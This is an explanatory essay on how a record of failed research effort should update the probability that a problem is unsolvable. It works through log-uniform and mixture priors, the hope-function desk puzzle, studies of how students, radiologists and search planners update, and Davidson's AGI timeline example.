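# Problems that may have no solution: how failed effort changes the odds and the value of further research

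## What does it mean to give a problem an unknown difficulty and a chance of being unsolvable?

A problem has unknown difficulty when nobody can estimate, even to the nearest factor of ten, how much work a solution would take. Examples include building an economical fusion reactor and settling the Goldbach conjecture, the claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Giving a laptop to every child would also be a huge job, but a competent planner could roughly estimate the cost. With some problems, it is also unclear whether a solution exists. Researchers and their funders must still decide how much to spend, and often their main evidence is a long record of failed attempts. Those attempts may have failed because the problem needs more work than anyone has yet put in, or because no amount of work would be enough.

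A probability model can include both explanations at once. Suppose a visitor has three keys to try in a locked door. She gives each key a 25% chance of being the right one, which leaves a 25% chance that none of them fits. These probabilities, set before she tries any key, are her *prior*. The first key doesn't turn. Three equally likely possibilities remain, so her probability that no key fits rises to one third. This updated probability is her *posterior*. *Odds* are the ratio of the probability that a claim is true to the probability that it is false. Here, the odds that no key fits have risen from 1:3 to 1:2. The *hazard* is the chance that the next try succeeds, given that all earlier tries failed. It was 25% for the first key and is one third for the second.

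A research problem has no countable set of approaches to try, but people can measure, at least roughly, how much effort they have spent on it.

### The threshold model

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a deliberately crude model in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). Each problem has a difficulty, D, and stays wholly unsolved until total effort reaches D, when it is completely solved. Effort can be measured in dollars or researcher-years, as long as the unit stays the same. The graph of success against effort is therefore a single step. Nobody knows beforehand where that step lies, and averaging over its possible positions gives a smooth rising curve.

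The model suits one-off problems, those that people need to solve only once and that have no obvious class of similar tasks to compare them with. By contrast, someone who has proofread many pages can predict quite well how long a book will take, even though each page is different. Splitting a research question into parts doesn't make it as predictable because, as Cotton-Barratt points out, one part may contain nearly all of the difficulty, and finishing the others then helps very little.

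*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024), a restatement of the model on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates whether a problem is all-or-nothing from whether its difficulty is known. A railway is all-or-nothing because a half-built one is worth next to nothing, but its builders know the cost to within a factor of two or three. Fermat's last theorem was also all-or-nothing, but Fermat could not have said whether a proof needed six more months or three more centuries. The model's threshold captures only the all-or-nothing part, so the ignorance has to come from a prior over the difficulty D.

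Unlike a fixed threshold, the economist Wu's model in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) allows for luck. A solver thinks up approaches, each valid or flawed, and effort on a valid approach succeeds at random, at a steady rate. That rate represents the problem's difficulty. It is high for an easy problem, low for a hard one, and zero for one that nobody can solve. Two equally able teams could therefore solve the same problem after quite different amounts of work, which a fixed D rules out. Cotton-Barratt expected such refinements to change little, though he gave no calculation in that post. Some arithmetic supports him when difficulty is very uncertain. If success arrives at one steady rate, the middle half of the possible waiting times spans a factor of about five, which is small compared with uncertainty about difficulty that spans a factor of ten thousand.

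### Why each order of magnitude gets an equal share

Under Cotton-Barratt's test, someone doesn't know the order of magnitude of D if, for every difficulty X, they give at most 30% probability to D lying between X and 10X. The 30% threshold is adjustable, and a lower threshold requires greater uncertainty about D.

A prior that makes every difficulty from 1 to 10,000 units equally likely is overconfident, though it looks modest. It puts 90% of its probability on a single order of magnitude, 1,000 to 10,000, so it fails the 30% test badly. A prior that gives the same probability to each tenfold step (1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000) puts 25% on each and passes. This prior is called *log-uniform* because it is uniform in the logarithm of D. A log-uniform prior passes the test whenever its range covers at least three and a third tenfold steps.

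The log-uniform prior passes the test, but it isn't the only candidate. Cotton-Barratt argues only that it is a tolerable approximation over the range that matters, which is why he calls it *locally* log-uniform. Deep uncertainty tends to smooth a person's beliefs, so on a logarithmic scale they will probably form one broad hump that is nowhere very far from flat. In the example he draws, the flat approximation is never wrong by much more than a factor of two across the central range. finm says more bluntly that the true distribution is almost certainly not log-uniform and that the shape is a convenience.

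Statisticians have an older and more ambitious argument for the same shape. The physicist Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, started from a rule of consistency: people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities. Let one person measure difficulty in researcher-years and another in researcher-hours, with c hours to the year, and suppose that neither has any idea of the scale of the problem. If their ignorance is the same, they should use the same density function p. They are also describing the same outcomes, so the probability that the first gives to a small interval around D must equal what the second gives to the matching interval around cD. Together these two demands require

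c · p(cD) = p(D), for every positive c.

Setting D = 1 gives p(c) = p(1)/c, so the density must be a constant divided by D. The area under this curve from X to 10X is the same for every X, so every tenfold range of D gets an equal share of the probability.

Norton (2008), a philosopher of science, works through this derivation for an unknown length of time in *Ignorance and Indifference* and finds a weakness in it. The two people don't have quite the same knowledge, because they know how their units relate. Someone who works in minutes knows that her figure will be a sixtieth of her colleague's figure in seconds. Norton grants that this difference plausibly doesn't matter, but that is weaker than a proof from symmetry. His doubt is stronger for research, because anyone who estimates D in researcher-years already knows something about scale, such as roughly how long a career lasts and how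 many researchers the world employs.

His larger objection is that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. He uses an example from Keynes, in which a man is known only to come from France, Ireland or Great Britain. If the three countries are equally likely, the probability of France is one third. If Ireland and Great Britain are grouped as the British Isles, and the two options are equally likely, it is one half. The same problem arises with difficulty. Suppose D is between 1 and 100 units of effort. Someone who considers all values of D in that range equally likely has a median estimate near 50. Someone else might think in terms of speed, the fraction of the problem that one unit of effort completes, and consider all speeds from 1/100 to 1 equally likely. His median speed corresponds to a difficulty of about 2. Both claim to know nothing about the difficulty, but their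 median estimates differ by a factor of about 25.

The log-uniform prior avoids this trap, since its midpoint is 10 whether we measure effort or speed. But Norton notes, in a parallel puzzle about mixtures of wine and water, that any number of other functions would pass the same check. So anyone who adopts the prior is judging that each order of magnitude is equally likely, rather than expressing complete ignorance. That judgement is reasonable for research, because people who disagree about a hard problem usually disagree by factors, but someone might still reject it.

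### Why the range needs ends, and what follows

A density proportional to 1/D cannot run from zero to infinity, because every tenfold range of D would have the same probability, and infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to one. It therefore needs a lower bound a, the least effort at which a solution is plausible, and an upper bound b, both of which are matters of opinion. Cotton-Barratt mentions a Pareto distribution as an alternative with no upper bound.

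Firm knowledge about one end of the range can also make the flat shape inaccurate. If a project contains a routine part that will certainly require 1,000 units, the distribution should put no probability below 1,000 and may put much of it just above. If a slow but sure method requires 100,000 units, and the only uncertainty is whether a quicker one can be found, the distribution has a spike at 100,000. Cotton-Barratt gives both as cases where the approximation fails near one end but may still work over the rest of the range.

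With a and b in place, the chance of success by any level of effort takes two lines to work out. The density must have a total area of one between a and b. The area under 1/D between those points is ln(b/a), where ln is the natural logarithm, so the density is 1/(D · ln(b/a)). Adding up that density from a to some level of effort z gives

chance of success by effort z = ln(z/a) / ln(b/a).

In words, it is the share of the range, on a logarithmic scale, that the work has covered.

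If a = 1 and b = 10,000, ten units of effort give a 25% chance of success, a hundred give 50%, and a thousand give 75%. Going from 1 unit to 10 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, though the second increase takes a thousand times as much effort. Each doubling of total effort within this range adds about 7.5 percentage points, so the expected returns are logarithmic. Planning around a single "best guess" at the difficulty would miss most of this. The median difficulty is 100 units, while the average is about 1,086 because the few very hard cases raise it.

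### Adding a chance that there is no solution

The formula reaches 100% at z = b, which means that anyone who works to the end of the range is certain to succeed. For many problems that is not credible. A reader of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* illustrated this by asking how long one should expect to practise the levitation spell from *Harry Potter* before it works. Cotton-Barratt replied that he should have stated the model's assumption that the task is possible. He suggested using the model for the chance of success if a solution exists, and then multiplying the value of the work by p, the probability that one does. He also thought that in practice people hardly need to track how p changes, since they can make their best estimate today and act on it.

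That is right for a single decision taken today, but it leaves open where today's estimate should come from. Decades of failed work on a problem are part of the evidence about p, and a funder who keeps the same p from one budget to the next as failures accumulate is ignoring that evidence. Putting the chance of unsolvability into the prior itself fixes this, because the same evidence can then update both that chance and beliefs about D.

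Call that chance q. The *mixture prior* then has two parts:

- with probability q, no amount of effort solves the problem as posed;
- with probability 1 − q, the problem has a difficulty D, and D is log-uniform between a and b.

The first part is a *point mass*, a lump of probability that sits on one outcome and doesn't spread over a range. One may think of it as a difficulty of infinity. For any effort z between a and b, the chance of success becomes

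(1 − q) · ln(z/a) / ln(b/a).

Suppose q, the chance that the problem is unsolvable, is 20%, and the range is still 1 to 10,000. The remaining 80% is split evenly among the four tenfold steps, so each gets 20%. The chance of success by 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units of effort is then 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and more effort doesn't raise it any further.

The 30% test should be applied to the solvable part of the prior by itself. Suppose q is 50% and the solvable half is split evenly between two tenfold steps. Each step then holds 25% of the total belief, which would pass the test. But if the problem is solvable, each step has a 50% chance of containing its difficulty, which fails the test because it implies fairly precise knowledge of how hard the problem is.

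### Three things "unsolvable" can mean

A problem needs an exact wording before anyone can put a number on q. Cotton-Barratt speaks of the difficulty of proving *or disproving* the Goldbach conjecture. A counterexample would then count as success, and q covers only the possibility that neither a proof nor a disproof exists. Someone who set out only to prove the conjecture would have to add the chance that it is false, so q would be larger.

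Even when a problem's wording is fixed, people use "unsolvable" for three different situations. In the simplest, the problem is impossible as stated. For example, inventors spent centuries trying to build perpetual motion machines, which the laws of thermodynamics rule out.

A problem may also be ill-posed, meaning that its statement is defective, so people replace or drop it without ever solving or refuting the original. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand found that questions about picking geometrical objects at random, such as two points on a sphere, could have incompatible answers. Norton reports that Bertrand took this as a sign that the questions were badly posed.

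In the remaining case, a solution exists but needs more effort than anyone will ever supply. Strictly, this case doesn't belong in q, because enough effort would solve the problem. But the mixture prior gives no probability to finite difficulties above the upper bound b, so anyone who thinks D might exceed b has to include that probability in q or leave it out. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the problem is truly impossible and a 10% chance that it would take between 10,000 and 100,000 units. Her q is 20% if she ends her range at 10,000 and 10% if she ends it at 100,000, though her opinion of the problem barely changes. With the longer range, the other 90% spreads over five tenfold steps at 18% each.

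The same ambiguity runs through Cotton-Barratt's follow-up of December 2014, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, which makes p one of the factors in how tractable a problem is. It describes p both as the likelihood of eventual success and as the probability of success by the time spending reaches some stated level. The two are equal only if a problem still unsolved at that level can never be solved. As an example, Cotton-Barratt gives nuclear fusion a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent a hundred times what it has spent so far. Most of the other 50% must be the chance that fusion costs more than that, so treating all of it as q in the strict sense would greatly overstate the probability that fusion power is impossible.

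## How does failed effort change the probability that a problem is unsolvable?

Failed work raises the probability that a problem is unsolvable, for the same reason that the visitor grew more doubtful of her keys. A puzzle about a desk shows how far it rises over a long run of failures. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) asked students to imagine hunting for an important letter. An assistant puts such letters in the desk 80% of the time and somewhere else the other 20%. The desk has eight drawers, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of them. The searcher opens one drawer after another and finds nothing.

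Each empty drawer lowers the probability that the letter is in the desk but raises the probability that it is in the next drawer. The first probability, called the *long-run hope*, starts at 4/5 and falls to 7/9 after one empty drawer, 2/3 after four and 1/3 after seven. The second, called the *short-run hope*, starts at 1/10 and rises to 1/9, 1/6 and 1/3 at the same points.

### Deriving the formula

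The quickest way to get these numbers is to use odds, as Joshua B. Miller does in a solution he contributed to *Diminishing Hopes*, a Cut the Knot web page on the puzzle. Before the search, the odds that the letter is not in the desk are 1:4. Suppose k drawers are searched and all are empty. If the letter is not in the desk, the probability of this result is 1. If it is in the desk, it must be in one of the other 8 − k drawers, which has probability (8 − k)/8. The result is therefore 8/(8 − k) times as likely if the letter is not in the desk, and multiplying the starting odds by this factor gives 2:(8 − k). After four empty drawers, the odds are 2:4, so the probability that the letter is not in the desk is one third.

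The same steps apply to research. Before any work, the odds that the problem is unsolvable are q:(1 − q). If it is unsolvable, effort up to z is certain to fail. If it is solvable, effort up to z fails when the difficulty D lies between z and the upper bound b. In that solvable case, the chance of success by effort z is ln(z/a)/ln(b/a), so the chance of failure is 1 − ln(z/a)/ln(b/a) = ln(b/z)/ln(b/a).

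Two parts of the prior have survived the failure. All of q survives, because an unsolvable problem was never going to yield. Of the solvable part, 1 − q, only the fraction ln(b/z)/ln(b/a) survives. The probability that the problem is unsolvable is q's share of what is left:

P(unsolvable | failure up to z) = q / (q + (1 − q) · ln(b/z)/ln(b/a)).

For a problem that is certainly solvable, Cotton-Barratt describes the update as follows. Work without success rules out every difficulty below z, so one removes that part of the distribution and scales up the rest until it adds to one. In the mixture prior, failed work never removes any of the point mass on "unsolvable", so each rescaling makes it bigger. The solvable part stays log-uniform, over the shorter range from z to b.

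Cotton-Barratt adds the condition that the researchers would have recognised a solution if they had found one. The formula accounts only for the fact that they failed, though he expects people to learn more than that from their work. For instance, anyone can see that an extra $100 for fusion research today won't produce a reactor today.

The formula also works with priors that aren't log-uniform. Fanshawe (2015), in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, derived an equivalent one for people who look for things that may be absent, such as a tumour on an X-ray or a weapon in a suitcase. His version uses the share of possible places that the searcher has already checked, whether those places are separate boxes or one continuous area. If some places are more likely than others, the share must be measured by probability rather than area. A researcher with a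 different prior can therefore replace ln(b/z)/ln(b/a) with the fraction of her own probability for "solvable" that lay beyond the effort already spent.

Fanshawe's result also assumes that nothing seen in the empty places bears on whether the target exists. This holds fairly well for drawers but is doubtful in research, where a failed proof may reveal a great deal about whether the theorem is true.

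### Eight tenfold steps

Each drawer can represent a tenfold step in effort. Suppose a problem has a 20% chance of being unsolvable and, if it is solvable, would take between 1 and 10⁸ researcher-years to solve. That range contains eight tenfold steps, and spreading the remaining 80% evenly across them gives each a 10% chance. The upper end, 100 million researcher-years, is equivalent to a hundred thousand people working for a thousand years.

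| Effort spent without success (researcher-years) | Failed steps | Chance that the problem is unsolvable | Long-run hope: it is solved within the range | Short-run hope: the next step solves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/5 (20%) | 80% | 1/10 (10%) |
| 10 | 1 | 2/9 (22%) | 78% | 1/9 (11%) |
| 100 | 2 | 1/4 (25%) | 75% | 1/8 (13%) |
| 1,000 | 3 | 2/7 (29%) | 71% | 1/7 (14%) |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1/3 (33%) | 67% | 1/6 (17%) |
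| 100,000 | 5 | 2/5 (40%) | 60% | 1/5 (20%) |
| 1 million | 6 | 1/2 (50%) | 50% | 1/4 (25%) |
| 10 million | 7 | 2/3 (67%) | 33% | 1/3 (33%) |
| 100 million | 8 | 100% | 0% | none left |

If two hundred people work on the problem for fifty years (10,000 researcher-years) and fail, the chance that it is unsolvable rises from one in five to one in three. It reaches one half only after a million researcher-years, and two thirds after ten million. The last row shows 100% only because the range was chosen to end there.

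### Why one hope falls while the other rises

Dividing the original probability into ten equal shares explains both movements. Two shares belong to "unsolvable" and one belongs to each of the eight tenfold steps. Each failed step removes its own share. After four failures, six shares remain, so "unsolvable" has a probability of 2/6 and the next step has a probability of 1/6, as the table shows. Each remaining share is now a larger fraction of the total, including the shares of the steps still to come.

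Long-run hope falls with each failure because it is the sum of the shares for the untried steps, and fewer of those steps remain. Short-run hope is long-run hope divided by the number of steps left. It rises because the number of steps left falls faster than long-run hope does. After one failure it is 7/9 divided by seven, or 1/9, and after four it is 4/6 divided by four, or 1/6.

A searcher who starts out certain of success stays certain however many attempts fail. Falk and colleagues illustrate this with *The Six Napoleons*, in which Sherlock Holmes is sure that one of six plaster busts hides a pearl. As the busts are smashed, his long-run hope of finding the pearl stays at 100%, and his confidence in the next bust climbs until he is certain of the last one. They cite D. E. H. Jones, who objected in *New Scientist* in 1966 that a scientific detective would allow for his theory being wrong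 and might start at, say, 50%. The last bust would then have only a one-in-seven chance of holding the pearl after the other five proved empty. Likewise, if a researcher starts by giving zero probability to a problem being unsolvable, no amount of failure can be evidence that it is.

Short-run hope rises with each failure, but seen from the start, late steps are no better bets than early ones. Falk and colleagues illustrate this with Graham Greene's *Doctor Fischer of Geneva*, in which a rich man offers six guests a barrel of Christmas crackers. Five contain large cheques and one is supposed to contain a bomb, which may be a hoax. One guest pushes to the front because she believes the odds will never be so favourable again. Suppose the chance of a hoax is one half. The risk for whoever pulls next rises each time a cracker proves harmless, but the last guest faces that higher risk only if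 the bomb hasn't already gone off. Before anyone pulls a cracker, every place in the queue carries the same risk, 1/12.

Likewise, in the running example, each step has a 10% chance of containing the solution as seen from the start. The eighth step's chance rises to one in three only if the first seven fail, which has a 30% probability. The eighth step also takes 90 million researcher-years, compared with nine for the first, so the chance of success per researcher-year falls throughout.

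The rise also depends on searching somewhere new each time. Falk and colleagues imagine an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has opened and may open the same one again. Each failure lowers both the chance that the letter is in the desk and the chance that her next try finds it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) uses the same kind of model for a software agent that looks through a company's old orders for a missing specification. If the specification is there, every pass has the same chance of finding it. With the desk's numbers, an 80% chance that the letter is there and a one-in-eight chance of finding it on each try if it is, seven failures leave a 61% chance that it is in the desk. The chance that the next try succeeds falls from 10% to 7.6%. For the methodical searcher, both chances are 33% after seven failures.

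Repeated attempts are weaker evidence that a problem is unsolvable, and they don't bring the searcher closer to a solution. The threshold model doesn't allow for this, because it counts every unit of effort as progress towards D.

### Why the shift is slow

In this model, even a long record of failure usually raises the probability that a problem is unsolvable only slightly. The increase depends on how many times total effort has grown tenfold, and in an old field each tenfold increase takes a long time.

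In the field with 10,000 researcher-years behind it, the chance that the problem is unsolvable is 33.3%. If a very busy year adds 10% to that total and the problem remains unsolved, the chance rises to 33.6%. If the total doubles without a solution, the chance rises to 35.1%. Reaching 40% would take another 90,000 researcher-years of failed effort. That is 450 years at the original rate of 200 people, or about 24 years if the total grows by 10% every year.

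This explains why, after a disappointing decade, experts can reasonably feel they have learned almost nothing about whether their problem has a solution. They may have learned plenty about particular methods, but the formula doesn't include that kind of evidence.

The evidence from each failed step does get stronger near the end of the range. The first multiplies the odds on "unsolvable" by 8/7, while the seventh doubles them. Fanshawe calls this a "law of increasing returns", meaning that the more of an area someone has already searched, the more an equal further portion changes her mind. With q at 20%, the first four steps add 13 percentage points to the chance of unsolvability, and the next three add 33. But those three steps require an enormous amount of research, and reaching 95% takes about 78 million researcher-years of failure.

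Hardly any field will get near the end of a range this wide. For most real problems, then, the probability of being unsolvable will depend more on the starting value of q than on the record of failure.

### How well people make such updates

Falk and colleagues gave the desk puzzle and a matching one about a bus to 61 students, 36 of them undergraduates and 25 in their last year of high school. In the bus version, a tourist waits late in the evening at a stop with no timetable. There is a 60% chance that the route is still running, and if it is, the bus will come in one of the next six five-minute intervals. Each student answered one question about long-run hope and one about short-run hope. For one of the two, they gave three probabilities, and for the other, they said only whether the chance had gone up, gone down or stayed the same.

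The long-run hope fell in 35 of the 61 people's answers, and the short-run hope rose in 27. Only 12 people got both directions right, and nobody gave a correct set of three numbers. An earlier pilot with 42 law students had similar results, with 8 getting both directions right.

Most of the wrong answers came from keeping a probability fixed when it should have changed. Some students kept the chance that the letter was in the desk at 80% no matter how many drawers were empty. One of them wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others kept the chance for each unopened drawer at 10%, so their chance for the desk fell to 70%, 40% and 10% after one, four and seven empty drawers. The correct figures are 78%, 67% and 33%. These two mistakes accounted for 81 of the 122 answer forms.

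A research funder with the first habit would make the mistake of never becoming more doubtful. One with the second would become too doubtful, and after seven failed steps would put the chance of unsolvability at 90% instead of 67%.

Falk and colleagues suspect that the students thought of the probability as a property of the desk, like its colour, rather than a description of what the searcher knows. Their statistics courses may have made things worse. All of them had learned that earlier coin tosses don't affect later ones, and several applied that lesson to the desk search, where earlier results do matter.

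People did much better after a small change to the story. A pre-college student, the only person to solve both original puzzles, had pictured the 20% chance of the letter being elsewhere as two extra places. The researchers used his idea to write a version in which the letter is certainly in one of a desk's ten drawers, two of which are locked. The arithmetic is the same, but a letter in a locked drawer still exists, so this version is closer to a very hard problem than to an impossible one.

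Of 54 new students, 18 now gave three correct numbers, compared with none of the original 61. The comparison is rough because the groups were different, but a rise from none to a third is hard to attribute to chance. In a second survey, 109 students in Jerusalem answered both kinds of question about the locked drawers. Of these, 48 were right about the long-run hope and 73 were right about the next drawer.

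The improvement didn't carry over to the numerical bus puzzle, which both groups also answered. None of the 163 students got it right, including those who had just solved the desk problem. Falk and colleagues think the locked drawers have no natural counterpart at a bus stop. A funder considering a research field is in a similar position, because nothing in the field's history corresponds to the locked drawers.

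In *Waiting for the bus*, Teigen and Keren (2007) tested 16 versions of a simpler problem and found the same trouble. A bus leaves early on 10% of days and comes more than ten minutes late on another 10%. Fred arrives on time and waits ten minutes without seeing it. Only the early days and the very late days fit what he has seen, and they are equally common, so he has a 50% chance of still catching the bus. Most people answered 10% or 90%. They didn't discard the 80% of days that Fred's wait had ruled out and then compare the rest. The formula for unsolvability does both, discarding the difficulties below z and comparing the possibilities that remain.

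*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) reports that people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence, in abstract experiments, a more naturalistic experiment, sports betting and financial markets. One more failed year in an old field is very weak evidence. In the example above, adding 10% to 10,000 researcher-years multiplies the odds that the problem is unsolvable by only about 1.01. If the pattern carries over to research, which nobody has tested, people will read too much into one failed year and too little into failure that continues while total effort grows tenfold several times.

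### People who search for a living

Professional searchers might do better than students, since they regularly look for things that aren't there. Fanshawe looked at two studies in which radiologists read chest X-rays, half of which were normal. The experimenters told them to expect abnormalities in 30%, 50% or 73% of the images. The radiologists spent an average of 8 to 10 seconds on normal images when they expected few abnormalities and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected many. Fanshawe concluded that they gave up once the chance of an abnormality had fallen to just under 20%, assuming that they updated by his formula, searched at a steady pace and always stopped at the same level of doubt.

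The figures only partly support that conclusion. In one of the two studies, his estimate for the readers who expected 73% implies that they kept searching until the chance was about 8%. He also assumed the updating rule, so the fit can't show that the radiologists followed it. It does show that they searched longer when they had more reason to expect something, as they should under the formula.

Search-and-rescue planners calculate this update explicitly. They divide a search area into segments and assign a probability to each one and to the "rest of the world", meaning everywhere outside the area. This outside probability corresponds to q. After a team searches a segment and finds nobody, the planners recalculate. If the segment had a 10% chance of containing the missing person and the team was certain to find anyone there, an outside probability of 20% rises to 20/90, or 22%, just as it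 does after one empty drawer. If the team had only a 50% chance of finding someone who was there, it rises to 21%.

The starting probability that the missing person is outside the search area still comes from judgement, and Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, tested how stable that judgement is. He recruited 32 men at a search-and-rescue conference. All had formal training in the method, and they had served as planners in an average of about 26 incidents. Each studied a map of a 29-square-kilometre search area and the story of a missing deer hunter. Their first estimates averaged 80% for the hunter being inside the area and 17% for his being outside. Half then judged five segments of the area one at a time, while the others judged five routes by which he could have left it. Finally, everyone estimated the two overall probabilities again.

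Considering the ways out raised the average probability for the outside by about four percentage points, while considering the segments lowered it by nearly three. The difference was statistically significant but small, and only 11 of the 32 planners became more confident in the possibility they had examined in detail. Experience did not prevent the effect, which appeared in 8 of the 16 most experienced planners and 3 of the other 16, though a gap of that size could be chance.

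Hill found a much larger inconsistency by adding up the separate judgements. The planners who considered the ways out had given the outside as a whole 19%, but their probabilities for the five routes added up to 72% on average. The other group's probabilities for the five segments added up to 107%. Across both groups, 25 of the 32 planners gave the parts a higher total than they had given the whole.

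Hill worries that planners who spend their time on segments will start with too low a probability that the lost person is outside the search area, and that the recalculations will then take too long to correct it. He says the most common reason for a late rescue is that the search stayed inside the original area after the person had left it. The same arithmetic applies to research. If q starts at 5% instead of 20%, four failed steps raise the probability that the problem is unsolvable to about 10% instead of 33%.

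Researchers normally work on possible approaches, which correspond to the segments, and rarely list the ways a problem could have no solution. Hill suggests that planners, or half the team, might first consider how they could be wrong, but he adds that this could make them abandon the area too soon. His study can't show which starting figure is better, because the hunter was fictional. It also measured only the starting judgement, before any search had failed.

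An informal exercise did follow people through repeated failures. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*, written by the organiser of a planning workshop, describes sessions with three junior alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems behave as intended. They played *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game whose rules players normally learn by trying things out. In these sessions, they had to write a complete plan before making a move and put a probability on each step.

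Each of the three players decided that the level was basically impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and then gave that assumption about a 70% chance of being true. It was false. Each then picked another assumption they had thought unlikely, again gave it about 70%, and failed again. After a third round, all nine attempts had failed, and only one player had lowered their estimate, to 60%. If the estimates had been sound and the attempts independent, the probability of nine failures in a row would have been about 1 in 40,000.

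Three people and an organiser's recollection are weak evidence about researchers in general. A later group that included some more experienced people did better. One of them solved the level at the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate. Readers of the post pointed out that the players' logic was partly sound. A puzzle in a published game has a solution, so if everything else is ruled out, the doubtful assumption must be true. But the players were wrong to think they had ruled out everything else.

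In the model's terms, they were right to set q at zero and to expect each failure to raise the chance that the next idea would work. But their first estimate should have been much lower. With ten equally plausible assumptions, one of which must be true, the chances of success on the first three tries are 10%, 11% and 12.5%, if each earlier try fails. A research problem may have no solution, so each failure should also raise the probability that no assumption will work.

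## Why does the same failure move some priors far and others hardly at all?

In the running example, 10,000 researcher-years of failure raised the chance that a problem is unsolvable from 20% to 33%. That result depends on the log-uniform prior for difficulty. Someone with a different prior for difficulty could also start at 20%, see the same failure, and either become almost certain that no solution exists or barely change her mind.

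Failure counts against solvability only to the extent that a researcher expected a solvable problem to have been solved by now. Let S be the probability, in her view, that all the work so far would have failed if the problem is solvable. The failure multiplies her odds that the problem is unsolvable by 1/S. If she thought a solvable problem had a 50% chance of being solved by now, those odds double. If she gave it a 99% chance, they rise a hundredfold, and if she gave it 1%, they rise by only about 1%.

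Suppose she thinks a solvable problem has at least an even chance of needing more effort than anyone has yet spent. Then S is at least one half, so failure can at most double the odds that the problem has no solution, regardless of the rest of her prior.

### Four priors and one record

The simplest alternative to the log-uniform prior is a constant hazard, in which a solvable problem has the same known rate λ of being solved per unit of effort. The chance that a solvable problem is still unsolved after effort z is then e^(−λz), so failure multiplies the odds that the problem is unsolvable by e^(λz).

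Usually nobody knows the rate. The French mathematician Laplace dealt with this by treating each unit of work as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. His *rule of succession* amounts to imagining one success and one failure before the real trials begin, and then using the proportion of successes as the chance for the next trial. Adding more of these *virtual* failures makes the starting estimate less optimistic. With one virtual success and m virtual failures, the first trial has a chance of 1/(m + 1), and after each real failure the bottom of the fraction grows by one. The probability that n trials all fail is therefore

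m/(m + 1) × (m + 1)/(m + 2) × … × (m + n − 1)/(m + n) = m/(m + n),

because everything between the first top and the last bottom cancels. Failure multiplies the odds on unsolvability by 1 + n/m.

A Pareto prior has a lower bound a but no upper bound. The probability that a solvable problem needs more effort than z is (a/z)^α, where a small α means a long tail of very hard cases. Failure up to effort z therefore multiplies the odds that the problem has no solution by (z/a)^α, and each tenfold increase in failed effort multiplies them by the same amount. Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, notes that Fallenstein and Mennen favoured a Pareto prior for the arrival of human-level AI, partly because of Laplace's rule. For the log-uniform prior, which has an upper bound b, the factor is ln(b/a)/ln(b/z).

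For a fair comparison, each of the four priors gives a solvable problem a 50% chance of being solved within 10,000 researcher-years. The log-uniform prior from 1 to 100 million already does this. The constant hazard does it with a rate of about 0.00007 per researcher-year, the rule of succession with 10,000 virtual failures when each researcher-year is one trial, and the Pareto prior, starting at 1, with an α of about 0.075. The chance of unsolvability starts at 20% in every case, and the last four columns show it after different amounts of failed effort, in researcher-years.

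| Prior for a solvable problem | Factor on the odds | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | e^(λz) | 21% | 33% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| Rule of succession | 1 + n/m | 22% | 33% | 73% | 96% |
| Log-uniform | ln(b/a)/ln(b/z) | 29% | 33% | 40% | 50% |
| Pareto | (z/a)^α | 30% | 33% | 37% | 41% |

All four agree at 10,000 researcher-years because each gave a 50% chance of success by then. They also agree fairly well before that point. At 100,000 they differ widely, even though the problem, the record and the starting 20% are the same.

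A constant hazard assumes that we know how quickly a solvable problem tends to be solved. Failure for ten times the median effort would then be a 1-in-1,024 event, and the only other explanation is that there is no solution. The rule of succession allows a third explanation, that the problem is solvable but the chance of success per trial is lower than expected, so failure also makes that more likely. The log-uniform and Pareto priors include very slow problems from the start, so under either of them, failure after a hundred times the median effort is not very surprising.

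### Davidson's example

Davidson defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. He asked what probability someone should give AGI if she knew only how much work had gone into it since 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop founded the field, and that the work hadn't yet succeeded. His 2021 figures illustrate the update but are not a current forecast.

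If each calendar year counts as one trial, attempts to build AGI had failed 64 times by 2020. One version of the estimate starts with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible. If the remaining 80% follows Laplace's rule, which has one virtual failure and gives the first trial a 1/2 chance of success, the 64 failures multiply the odds of impossibility by 65. This raises the odds from 1:4 to 65:4, or a probability of 94%. If the first trial instead has a 1/100 chance of success, there are 99 virtual failures, the odds are multiplied by only 1.65, and the probability rises to 29%.

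The person who began with far more confidence in quick success ends with the lower forecast for 2036. Sixteen more trials would take place by then. Under Laplace's rule, these trials have a 20% chance of success if AGI is possible, but the probability that AGI is possible has fallen to 6%, so the overall chance is about 1.1%. With a first-trial chance of 1/100, the trials have only a 9% chance of success if AGI is possible, but the probability that it is possible is still 71%, so the overall chance is 6.3%.

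In a reply to a reader, Davidson gave the Laplace results as 92% and 1.6%, but the formula gives 94% and 1.1%. The formula exactly reproduces his 29% and 6.3%, as well as the other six rows of the table in his report, and the discrepancy doesn't affect the argument. In that table, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 1.2% to 7.9% as the first-trial chance rises from 1/1,000 to 1/50. It falls to 5.9% at a first-trial chance of 1/10, because the probability that AGI is impossible has risen to 67%.

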